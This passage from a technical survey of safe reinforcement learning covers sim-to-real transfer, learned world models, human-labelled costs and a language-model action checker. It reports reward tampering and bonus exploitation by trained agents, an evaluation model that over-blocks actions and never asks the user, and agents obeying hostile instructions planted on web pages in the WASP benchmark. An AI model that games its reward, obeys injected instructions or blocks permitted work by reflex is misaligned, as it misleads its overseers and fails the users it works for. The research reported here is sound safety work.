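Part of $v$ comes from chance, because $v$ compares sampled next states. In the example of the bold and cautious actions, all the versions have identical transition probabilities. If the two possible next states are one unit apart, $v$ is still about 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one. The penalty would make both actions look more costly by almost the same amount, with slightly more added to the safer one.

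Even so, SPiDR met the budget in each of six simulated transfer tasks in which all the training versions shared an error. In one, a four-legged robot trained with fixed floor friction and then ran on slipperier floors. In another, a race car trained in a simple model that ignored how its tyres grip the ground and was then tested in a more detailed model. Plain domain randomisation and training in a single version both exceeded the budget in all six tasks. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks, but on the race car only SPiDR met the constraint.

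A likely reason is that some situations are sensitive to many kinds of error. In the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, disagreement was greatest when the pole was nearly upright. An upright pole is unstable, so small errors in the motor strength or the pole's length have large effects there. Disagreement about the motor can therefore make the agent cautious in states where an unknown error in the length would matter. It would not make the agent cautious on the windy bridge, where the car's behaviour hardly depends on the parameters that vary between versions.

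As and colleagues also compared the total penalty with the amount by which the simulator underestimated the cost. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, but the margin was close to zero in a task with a walking humanoid. A slightly larger shared error might have led to a constraint violation there.

The ensemble can be small, but it needs more than one version, because with $n = 1$ there is no disagreement and SPiDR is the same as plain domain randomisation. As and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks, and the policies stayed within the budget whenever $n$ was at least 8. Ensembles of up to 32 added little to the training time. A larger ensemble gives a better estimate of the disagreement, but it still omits any effect that the programmers left out of the simulator, such as a crosswind.

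### Planning for the worst version

A robust CMDP replaces the average over versions with the worst case:

$$\max_{\xi \in \Xi} C_\xi(\pi) \le c,$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of environments that the designers consider possible. The policy with an accident probability of 0.05 on ice would fail this test, however rare the icy versions were. The guarantee holds if the real environment belongs to $\Xi$. A crosswind that the designers left out of the set is as dangerous here as it is for SPiDR.

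These problems are hard to solve because the worst environment for reward may differ from the worst for cost. For a delivery robot, a heavy load might be the worst case for speed and a light load the worst case for skidding. A Lagrangian method adds the policy change that would improve reward to the one that would reduce cost. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues show in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that when these changes come from different environments, even just two, they can cancel out and leave the method stuck at a poor policy.

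They proposed setting a performance target and, at each update, reducing whichever was worse, the shortfall in performance or the excess cost. They claimed to prove that this always leads to a nearly optimal policy, but a correction at the start of their paper now withdraws the main result because one step of the proof was wrong. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding such a policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With several robust constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard.

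With a single constraint, designers could avoid much of this difficulty by making reconnaissance robust. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. The worst-case threat of a fixed baseline is

$$\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = \beta\left(d(s,a) + \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_{s'\sim P}\left[E_\eta[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s',a')]\right]\right).$$

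The proof of the RP bound still works, because the difference between two worst cases is never greater than the worst-case difference. Every policy that uses only secure actions, and starts with one, then stays within the budget throughout the set. But the agent may lose a lot of reward, because the worst case in this recursion can differ at each step. For example, the delivery robot might carry a heavy load whenever it brakes and a light one whenever it turns, although a real load stays the same for the whole journey.

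### A stage between simulation and reality

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a stage of training under realistic conditions before a robot is deployed in the real world. In the first stage, Sim, the robot learns to navigate with its camera in many randomised rooms, using one policy to reach its destination and a backup policy to avoid obstacles. In the second stage, Lab, it continues to learn in more realistic rooms, and the backup policy takes over when a safety critic predicts that the next action would make a collision unavoidable.

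The critic learns from how close the robot comes to an obstacle, so it can learn what is dangerous before a collision happens. Depending on the setting, Hsu and colleagues recorded 4 to 77 per cent fewer safety violations in the Lab stage than with earlier methods. Some violations remained, so collisions in the Lab must do little damage. As and colleagues describe the Lab as a high-fidelity simulator, where collisions are harmless but conditions differ from those in the real rooms.

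At the end of the Lab stage, Hsu and colleagues calculate a guarantee for rooms that the robot has not seen. They use a statistical method called PAC-Bayes, which trains a distribution of policies instead of a single policy. The guarantee depends on how well these policies performed in the Lab rooms and how far the distribution moved during the Lab stage. Nobody has to specify the range of possible rooms, but the Lab rooms must come from the same distribution as the real ones. If all the Lab floors are dry, the guarantee does not cover a wet kitchen.

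The guaranteed success rates in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* are between 70 and 90 per cent. Even 90 per cent allows failure in one new room out of ten, which is ten times a budget of 0.01. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a policy meets that budget would take about 300 Lab rooms without a failure, even for a single fixed policy. Hsu and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces. This is a useful check on the method, but ten spaces are too few to confirm a rate of this kind.

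### Simplifications with a known structure

Engineers sometimes know exactly what their simulator leaves out. A drone moves sideways by tilting, and a simple simulator may assume the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the real drone, a separate controller takes time to turn the body to that tilt. Rabiei and colleagues call this a cascade system, because the tilt affects the drone's position but not the reverse.

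They train the policy in the simple simulator with an accident budget $c$, then run it with the tilt controller. The accident probability is at most

$$c + \frac{M}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0 + \mu W\right).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, $\alpha$ is the fraction of an error that remains after one step, and $\mu$ is the error that each unit of change in the command adds. $W$ limits the total change in the commands over the flight, and $M$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the next position and velocity.

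Suppose $M = 0.001$ per degree, $\alpha = \mu = 0.5$, and the drone starts with no error. If the commands change by 20 degrees in total, the second term is 0.02. This term is the same for a flight of 200 steps as for one of 2,000, whereas $T\epsilon$ would grow tenfold, because old errors decay and only new changes in the commands add risk. An engineer could reserve part of the accident budget for this term, or make the policy change its commands more gently.

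The theorem requires the simple simulator to be exactly right about everything except the delay in the tilt, so it does not cover, for example, a gust of wind that pushes the drone sideways. It also requires some randomness in the drone's motion, because without it any error in the tilt gives a total variation distance of 1. The equations Rabiei and colleagues give for their test drone contain no random term.

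The idea was tested only in simulation. A drone had to fly to a point on the edge of a forbidden area without crossing the edge. It made 100 simulated flights with each setting of its tilt controller. It entered the forbidden area only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, so that the drone tended to swing past the commanded tilt. This supports the theorem's prediction that better tracking makes transfer safer.

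The test does not confirm the guarantee. The theorem limits the expected *total* number of unsafe steps, but the training program limited a discounted average per step to 0.025, which would allow at least five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight. The 100 clean flights at the better settings also show only that the probability of failure is below about 0.03.

### Keeping the simulator isolated

All these methods also assume that simulated actions have no effect outside the simulator. This is easy to ensure for a program that only calculates the position of a car, but harder when the agent acts through software, because a test system may share an account or network connection with a live one. For example, a training program for warehouse robots could send its practice commands to the real robots.

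Isolation matters especially for reconnaissance, where engineers deliberately make the agent try dangerous actions and may oversample the worst ones. Maeda and colleagues simulated five billion steps. If one step in a billion had sent a command to a real machine, the machine would have received about five commands, many of them probably from the most dangerous situations in the training data.

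## Simulators learned from data and human judgement

Engineers wrote the equations for most of the simulators described so far, and someone also defined the cost function by hand. For a task such as loading a dishwasher, nobody has a good simulator, and it would be hard to write a cost function that covers every way a robot could mishandle a wine glass. Designers can instead learn the simulator from recordings and the cost function from people's judgements of which behaviour is dangerous.

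### A model trained on safe recordings

A learned simulator, or dynamics model, is usually a neural network that predicts what happens next. The training data are recordings of observations $o_t$, such as camera images, and the actions between them. Given the observations up to step $t$ and the next $K$ actions, the network predicts the next $K$ observations, and training reduces the error

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\hat o_{t+k} - o_{t+k}\right\|^2.$$

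Training the network to predict many steps ahead helps limit the build-up of errors over a rollout. The designers can then give it any sequence of actions, including ones nobody has tried, but its predictions may be wrong in situations its training data didn't cover. Careful drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain few of the events that are most important for a safety simulator to predict.

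*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect on Vista and GEM, two models that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. For each of 100 real accidents recorded on dashcams, the models received an image from about half a second before the collision and the path that the car then took. Vista predicted a collision in 9 per cent of the scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. In the other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, the other vehicle swerved or vanished, or the car left the path it had been given.

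If designers ran the RP algorithm's reconnaissance in a model that missed nine out of ten collisions, an action with a true threat of 0.01 would appear to have a threat of 0.001. More rollouts would not correct this error, and a penalty for disagreement between models might not either if all the models had learned from the same safe recordings.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses this bias by adding about 6,200 clips of real crashes to the training data and giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model predicted 86 per cent of the collisions. It also predicted a collision in 8 per cent of uneventful clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because its training and test accidents came from the same collection.

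A test with a research van avoids that problem. A human driver approached a pedestrian dummy in six trials, and the researchers afterwards used each model to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model led to braking at all 30 decision points, and Vista at 30 per cent of them. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 decision points.

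*ReSim* (2025) gets the missing data from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator, by choosing steering angles and speeds at random. Both remedies depend on crashes that have already happened, on real roads or in a simulator someone else built, and the makers of a new kind of machine may not have data from either source.

### Learning the cost by asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, presented an algorithm called ReQueST for tasks where nobody has written down the reward or the unsafe states. It assumes that a person can recognise both but has limited time to answer questions. The procedure is as follows:

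1. From recorded behaviour, train a model of the starting states and a forward model of the transitions. Together they give any imagined trajectory $\tau$ a likelihood

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

2. Construct a trajectory that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how informative the trajectory would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be.
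3. Ask the person to label each transition in it as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels. With $p(k|s,a,s')$ as their average probability for label $k$ and $R_k$ as a fixed value for that label, the estimated reward is

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_k p(k|s,a,s')\,R_k.$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
6. Let the agent act through model predictive control, using the forward model to predict states and $\hat R$ to evaluate them.

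Between the first and last steps, the agent encounters unsafe states only in simulation. The person also sees what the reward model has learned before any agent acts on it.

### Choosing the questions

In each round, ReQueST constructs one trajectory for each of four versions of $J$. One version looks for *uncertainty*, measured by the disagreement among the $m$ reward networks:

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{Tm}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_i^{(t)} \,\|\, p^{(t)}\right).$$

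Here $p_i^{(t)}$ is the label probabilities that network $i$ gives to transition $t$ of the trajectory, and $p^{(t)}$ is their average over the networks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ and is zero if they agree. In a navigation task where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap, these trajectories clustered around the edges of the goal and trap regions, so the answers helped the networks learn the regions' exact shapes.

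Another version maximises *predicted reward* to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Early in the navigation task, the networks had been trained on neutral states near the start and good states further up and to the right, and they extrapolated that the far corner would be better still. ReQueST queried the user about that corner, and the user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before an agent could exploit it.

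Minimising predicted reward produces behaviour that the networks already predict to be *unsafe*. In a car-racing game, the car in these trajectories left the road as quickly as possible. This resembles the RP algorithm's oversampling of dangerous events, but it can only find dangers that the reward model can already predict to some extent. The last version therefore looks for trajectories with high *novelty*, which is the average distance from those the person has already labelled. It is most useful early on, when the networks have learned too little for their disagreement to be informative.

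The value of each criterion depended on the task. Leaving out the unsafe trajectories hurt the results most in the racing game, while in navigation only leaving out the uncertain ones made a difference.

### Tests with simulated users

In the navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner during the test, with the trap between it and the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that used labels only for states the agent had reached in training. ReQueST learned to label every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods did not learn about any unsafe state, and their agents failed in 75 per cent of the tests.

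The task was designed to favour imagined states, and its forward model was written by hand. ReQueST also ran with $\lambda = 0$ and single-step trajectories, so it could query any point on the map, even one the agent was unlikely to reach in one move. A model learned from recordings near the starting corner might not have captured the trap at all. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

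The racing game was a harder test because ReQueST had to learn its forward model from images. Its agent earned more reward than those of both competing methods, and performed best when the trajectories had to follow the forward model exactly. In all these experiments, however, a program with access to the true rewards supplied the labels, so they contained no human mistakes.

The recordings came from random driving, which may enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that one forward model can be reused for many later tasks, which reduces the number of unsafe states per task. If random driving causes 50 crashes and the model is used for ten tasks, that is five crashes per task, but all 50 happen before the first task begins. Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe demonstrations by experts could be used instead.

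ReQueST also sets no limit on danger. In the navigation task, a good transition was worth 1 and an unsafe one $-10$, so the planner would take one unsafe step to gain 11 more good ones. To add a constraint, designers could use the predicted probability of the label "unsafe" as the cost $d(s,a)$ and run reconnaissance with it. Any bound on danger would then depend on the accuracy of both the forward model and the labels.

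### Human contractors in a three-dimensional game

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent sees a small arena in first person and has about 15 seconds to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the task, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determines the agent's reward, so touching a block counts as tampering with the reward.

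Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. Their 15,000 recordings trained the forward model. Contractors spent another ten hours judging imagined clips. They drew a curve under each clip, rather than choosing labels, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The 500 clips in the first round came from random actions. For the second round, the researchers constructed 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

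Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns by acting in the game. In the arena without walls, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. It received a penalty of 1 for each fall, and penalties of 5 or 10 stopped it from learning the task. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors recording data. A twentieth of 900 is still 45 falls. Rahtz and colleagues say that they didn't try very hard to prevent the contractors' falls and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

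The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, and R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. In the version with blocks, R2D2 pushed the blocks apart to fix its reward at a high level and ate hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent learned its rewards from people rather than from the blocks, and was the only agent that could do the task, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

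Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole process. The agent was about as safe as before, which seems to contradict the results from driving. This is probably because the contractors had to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to an edge or a block. The forward model therefore only has to predict the approach, which safe recordings contain, and it doesn't matter if it is wrong about the fall. This doesn't work when there is no warning. For example, a robot's grip on a porcelain cup can look safe until the cup is already falling.

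Many of the agent's failures came from the forward model. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours, which made the clips hard to judge. The agent also exploited a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. The bonus applied when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, so the agent could collect it repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

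The forward model was not accurate enough to test the finished agent over a whole episode, so nobody could confirm its safety before it acted in the real game. The researchers also chose some of the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in that game, which they admit would not be possible in a real application. The reported number of training falls excludes falls in these trials. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a 15-second episode.

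In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman, Du and colleagues, 2026), a person plays inside the learned simulator to produce informative trajectories. The reward model then learns from which trajectories people prefer and the safety reasons they give. Preferences led to better performance than other kinds of feedback, and the reasons could improve safety significantly.

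### Language models that predict consequences

An agent that uses a computer for someone also needs to predict what an action will do before taking it. No one can write a simulator of every website and program, but a language model has been trained on enough text about them to describe a likely outcome in words.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the effects of a desktop and web agent's actions before they are carried out. For example, the agent might propose changing the computer's main version of Python to get a project running, which solves the immediate problem but may break other software that depends on the old version. Before each action, SafePred gives the language model the current screen in text form, the task and plan, the most recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. The model predicts the immediate change on the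 screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any rules that the action would break. A fixed formula converts this output into a risk score $r(a)$, and the agent may act only if the score is at or below a set threshold, $r(a) \le \tau$. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

The main experiment used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predicting model. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules and the percentage it completed. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions planted on web pages. HarmonyGuard, also based on Qwen3-Max, checks actions without predicting their consequences.

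| | No protection | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, rules kept | 87.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| OS-Harm, completed | 22.0 | 24.0 | 35.0 |
| WASP, rules kept | 54.8 | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| WASP, completed | 63.1 | 76.2 | 97.6 |

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from foresight. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. When the systems only had to label single steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. The advice SafePred gives after rejecting an action may matter more.

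These results show measured reductions in harmful behaviour, but they do not provide the guarantee that a solved CMDP would. The risk score is not a probability, and the threshold limits the risk of each action but not the total for a task. Another language model judged whether the agent had kept to the rules. The percentages correspond to one breach in 100 OS-Harm tasks and two in 84 WASP tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of real use, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the breach rate is below about 5 per cent for OS-Harm and 7 per cent for WASP.

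SafePred checks every action automatically. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied agents that could decide for themselves when to consult a simulator, and found that they failed to use it effectively to look ahead. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent may have only bad actions to choose from. If none of the simulated outcomes looks good enough, the agent is told why and proposes new actions.

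A prediction can also be correct and still leave out what matters for safety. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, give the example of an agent about to install a software update. The model correctly predicts that the installation will succeed but omits that the update comes from an unverified source. Human judges found 86.1 per cent of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible. Hu and colleagues then tested how models chose between carrying out an action, asking the user first and blocking it. One model wrongly approved only 0.08 per cent of the unsafe actions, or about two in 2,400. But it blocked 99.9 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and never asked the user when it should have, so its low error rate came largely from a tendency to block actions.

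## Continuing to learn in the real environment

An agent trained entirely in simulation picks up faults that only real experience can correct, whether engineers wrote the simulator or a network learned it from recordings. Some faults make the agent too cautious. A car trained with SPiDR's penalty, for example, slows down wherever the simulated versions disagree, even if the real road has plenty of grip. Other faults, such as leaving the crosswind out of every version, make it reckless.

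Accidents now do real damage, so the constraint must hold for every policy the agent uses on the way, and not only for the final one. If $\pi_n$ is the policy in real episode $n$, the requirement is

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi_n) \le c \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

Even then, accidents can still happen at up to the budgeted rate.

### When SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER, the algorithm presented in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious fallback policy $\eta$, which designers can train beforehand in a simulator or from a fixed set of recordings. SOOPER then learns another policy that earns more reward, along with a model of the environment. The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state, and the spread of their predictions, $\sigma_n(s,a)$, measures the model's uncertainty in episode $n$.

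Before each real action, SOOPER adds up the cost already incurred and a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. The learning policy may act only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k d(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < c.$$

Otherwise the fallback takes over. The estimate $Q_n$ comes from rollouts in the learned model, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback:

$$Q_n(s,a) = E_\eta\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(d(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\bigr) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

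Without the term $\lambda\sigma_n$, this would be the threat of the action with $\eta$ as the baseline. The term penalizes the agent for every step on which the model's predictions are uncertain.

Suppose the budget is 5 and a robot has already incurred a cost of 2. It proposes to cross a patch of floor, and the model predicts a further cost of 1.5 if the fallback takes over afterwards. The robot has never been near this patch, so the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 5.5, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. A few episodes later, the robot has driven near the patch and the penalty has dropped to 1. The total is now 4.5, so the robot may cross.

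### A simulation that ends at the fallback

After each real episode, SOOPER updates its model and trains the learning policy inside it. Simulated crashes are harmless, so this training has no constraint. But a simulated run ends as soon as the test would have handed control to the fallback in reality, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward the fallback would go on to receive.

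Suppose a delivery robot can take a route close to some shelves or a wider one. The wider route earns 70 and never fails the test. The close route earns 100 in a simulation without this ending, but in reality the test would interrupt the robot after it had earned 30, and the slow fallback would earn another 20. A robot trained without the ending would keep choosing the close route and being interrupted. With the ending, the close route earns only 50 in simulation, so the robot learns to take the wider one.

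SAILR, the intervention algorithm of Wagener and colleagues, also ends runs when its backup policy takes over, but the final reward is chosen by hand. If it is too high, the agent may seek out interventions, and if it is too low, the agent may avoid places where a brief handover would have been worthwhile. SOOPER uses its estimate instead, so no one has to choose this reward. Because the estimate is low, the real agent should also earn at least as much as the simulation predicts, if the model is accurate.

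In an ablation on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car, the agent trained without these endings still incurred high costs. It had no signal that the fallback would intervene, so it did not learn to avoid interventions. With the endings, SOOPER used the fallback less as training went on.

The simulated reward also includes a bonus proportional to $\sigma_n$, so planning favours uncertainty even though the safety test penalises it. This draws the agent towards the least familiar places that the test permits. This exploration matters because the best policy may fail the test at first, when the penalties are large. Some earlier methods began with a phase of exploration that ignored reward, so the agent could perform badly for a long time before it started on its task.

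### What the theorems promise

SOOPER comes with a safety theorem and a theorem about reward. The safety theorem states that, with high probability, every episode meets the budget. It makes the following assumptions:

- Random disturbances to the state follow a normal distribution.
- The environment, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designers know limits on how fast they change.
- The model's error bars contain the truth with high probability.
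- The fallback meets the budget in every environment that the designers consider possible at the start, and in every state it is at least as safe as the best policy within the budget.

The weight $\lambda$ in the theorem is very large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with a six-dimensional state, it is about 340 times a factor that depends on the maximum cost and the width of the error bars, divided by the size of the random disturbances. In practice, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune. In the pole task, larger values consistently kept the agent within the budget but earned less reward than smaller ones.

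The proof also seems to have a gap for tasks where chance plays a large part. The test can allow a series of shortcuts that each carry slightly less risk than the budget, because a robot that gets through one shortcut has incurred no cost when it reaches the next. These risks can add up to several times the budget, as they can with a threshold of $x = c$ in the RP algorithm. The proof considers the case where the learning policy acts separately from the case where the fallback takes over. But which case occurs depends on chance, and after an unlucky step the cost can already be over the budget.

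The tree-search planner T-UCT avoids this problem by subtracting the *expected* danger of each action from the budget. The SOOPER argument does hold in a deterministic environment, where the agent incurs exactly the cost that the test predicted.

The reward theorem concerns *regret*, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with always using the best safe policy:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\bigr) \le O\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

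Here $J$ is a policy's expected reward, and $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the average loss is certain to approach zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Even if $\Gamma$ grew as slowly as $\log(N \log N)$, the bound on the average loss would rise for about the first 500 episodes. The theorem shows that SOOPER eventually finds the best safe policy in a smooth enough environment, but it does not predict how quickly.

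### Benchmarks and a real race car

The experiments provide better evidence of speed. On five simulated tasks, each algorithm started with a policy trained under slightly wrong physics and continued to learn under the correct physics. The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, which don't guarantee that the constraints hold during learning. The researchers trained each algorithm five times per task and estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes. They recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, which is the right measure because the constraints must hold throughout learning.

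SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that met the budget. It also met the budget when it learned from camera images, and when its fallback was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator. Random disturbances to the agent's actions, of up to an eighth of their full range in either direction, did not cause violations, although the fallback had trained without them. Costs in most of these tasks build up over many steps, so the gap in the proof probably matters less here than it would for rare crashes.

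In a separate comparison, the choice of fallback affected how quickly the agent learned. The researchers halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made the goal harder to find. An agent whose fallback was to brake stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback was a policy trained on the larger goal. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

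In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions per second had much the same task as in the SPiDR trials, with three tyres as the obstacles. The fallback came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. Slow collisions again added little to this cost, so a run could include a gentle bump and still meet the budget. A second experiment gave similar results with a fallback trained on 25,000 steps of real driving. The results show that safe learning on a real machine is feasible, but five runs are too few to establish that the probability of an accident is small.

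### Planning an escape from unknown states

SOOPER needs a ready-made fallback. Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, describe an agent that calculates its own way back to safety. Their algorithm, E4, is for an agent that operates indefinitely without anyone resetting it. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results. If the agent can already plan a nearly optimal policy within the known states, it exploits that policy. Otherwise it repeats the following cycle:

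1. An exploration policy travels through known states until it reaches an unknown one.
2. In unknown states, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often.
3. When one more such action could use up the budget for the excursion, an escape policy heads back to the known states.
4. The agent then spends a long period in known states at low cost, so that the excursion does not push its long-term cost over the budget.

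To decide when to escape, the agent assumes that every step in an unknown state has the maximum cost, $d_{\max}$. It also assumes the worst transition probabilities in an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the probabilities consistent with its observations and the designers' prior knowledge.

In one example, $\gamma = 0.98$, $d_{\max} = 1$ and the budget is 25. After the costs of the journey to the unknown states, 17.53 remains for the excursion, enough for 21 steps at the maximum cost. The agent can always return within about three steps, so it can explore for 18. It must then spend 196 steps in known states before the next attempt, so it spends only a small part of its time exploring.

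Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 stays within the budget throughout its lifetime and finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. However, with the settings above (100 states, five actions, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 1), their formula requires roughly $10^{29}$ visits to each state before it counts as known. They suggest several ways to reduce this number, including a statistical bound that lowers it by a factor of 24 in one case, but no real robot could make enough visits for the guarantee to apply.

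The worst-case cost also makes E4 unsuitable for limiting the risk of most accidents. With a budget of 0.01 and a way back that takes three steps, the budget must cover at least four steps at the maximum cost, so no action may have an accident probability above 0.0025. If an unknown action could have an accident probability of 1, the agent can never enter an unknown state. E4 is better suited to costs such as energy or wear, where a single step can only do limited harm.

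### Choosing among policies from simulation

For some tasks, the agent doesn't have to learn a new policy in the real world. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) prepares a large collection of policies in simulation and uses real trials only to choose among them. Each policy aims for a different outcome, such as a different resting place for the puck in the paper's tests on a robot arm that plays hockey. An evolutionary algorithm makes small random changes to the policies and tests them in simulators with different physical parameters. For each outcome, it keeps the policy whose worst safety score across the simulators is best.

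On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and safety score of every policy in the collection. They start from the simulated results and adjust after each trial. The robot considers only policies that satisfy

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x) \ge \text{the safety limit},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted safety score of the policy for outcome $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\kappa$ sets the level of caution. Among these, it tries the one with the highest expected improvement in reward.

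In a simulated landing task, a craft had to hover at 100 metres in unknown gravity without ever dropping below 40. It hovered at about 200 metres in its first trial, because the predictions were too uncertain to show that policies taking it lower were safe. It descended over the following trials as the predictions improved.

If the safety model is accurate, each trial at $\kappa = 2$ has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of breaching the limit. Over 20 independent trials at that level, the chance of at least one breach would be 37 per cent. At $\kappa = 3$, the 20-trial chance would be less than 3 per cent, but the robot would rule out more safe policies.

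The table shows the average number of breaches per experiment. Each simulated experiment had 20 trials, and each one on the physical arm had up to 15. The alternatives are SafeAPT without a safety model that learns from real trials, SafeAPT with a collection evolved in only one version of the simulator, and a constrained search without a collection.

| Task | SafeAPT | No learned safety model | One simulator version | No collection |
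|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0 | 2.20 | 2.0 | 1.13 |
| Reaching with an arm | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Hockey, simulated | 0.07 | 15.73 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Hockey, physical arm | 0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.72 |

In simulated hockey, the robot without a learned safety model sent the puck too close to the edge in more than three quarters of its trials, although its policies had been the safest available in simulation. Learning from real trials removed almost all of these breaches. SafeAPT had no breaches in eight experiments on the physical arm. If we treat these experiments as 120 independent trials, the breach probability could still be as high as 2.5 per cent.

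SafeAPT found good policies within a few minutes of real interaction, and designers can change the target without running new simulations. But the robot can only use policies already in its collection. Kaushik and colleagues suggest refining the chosen policy afterwards with another safe search method.

### Fewer failures instead of none

Several older algorithms learn what is dangerous partly by failing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume that the agent's only information about danger is a signal that a failure has happened, and they point out that it must therefore fail a few times during training. Their conservative safety critic is designed to limit these failures by overestimating the probability of failure.

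An extra term in the training objective raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the records. Actions that the policy is likely to choose but that have rarely been tried therefore get a higher estimate than they would from the data alone. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with an estimated danger below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

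In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. An agent that would have fallen 100 times might still fall 50 times. The algorithm has a theoretical limit on the failure probability after each update, but one term of it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

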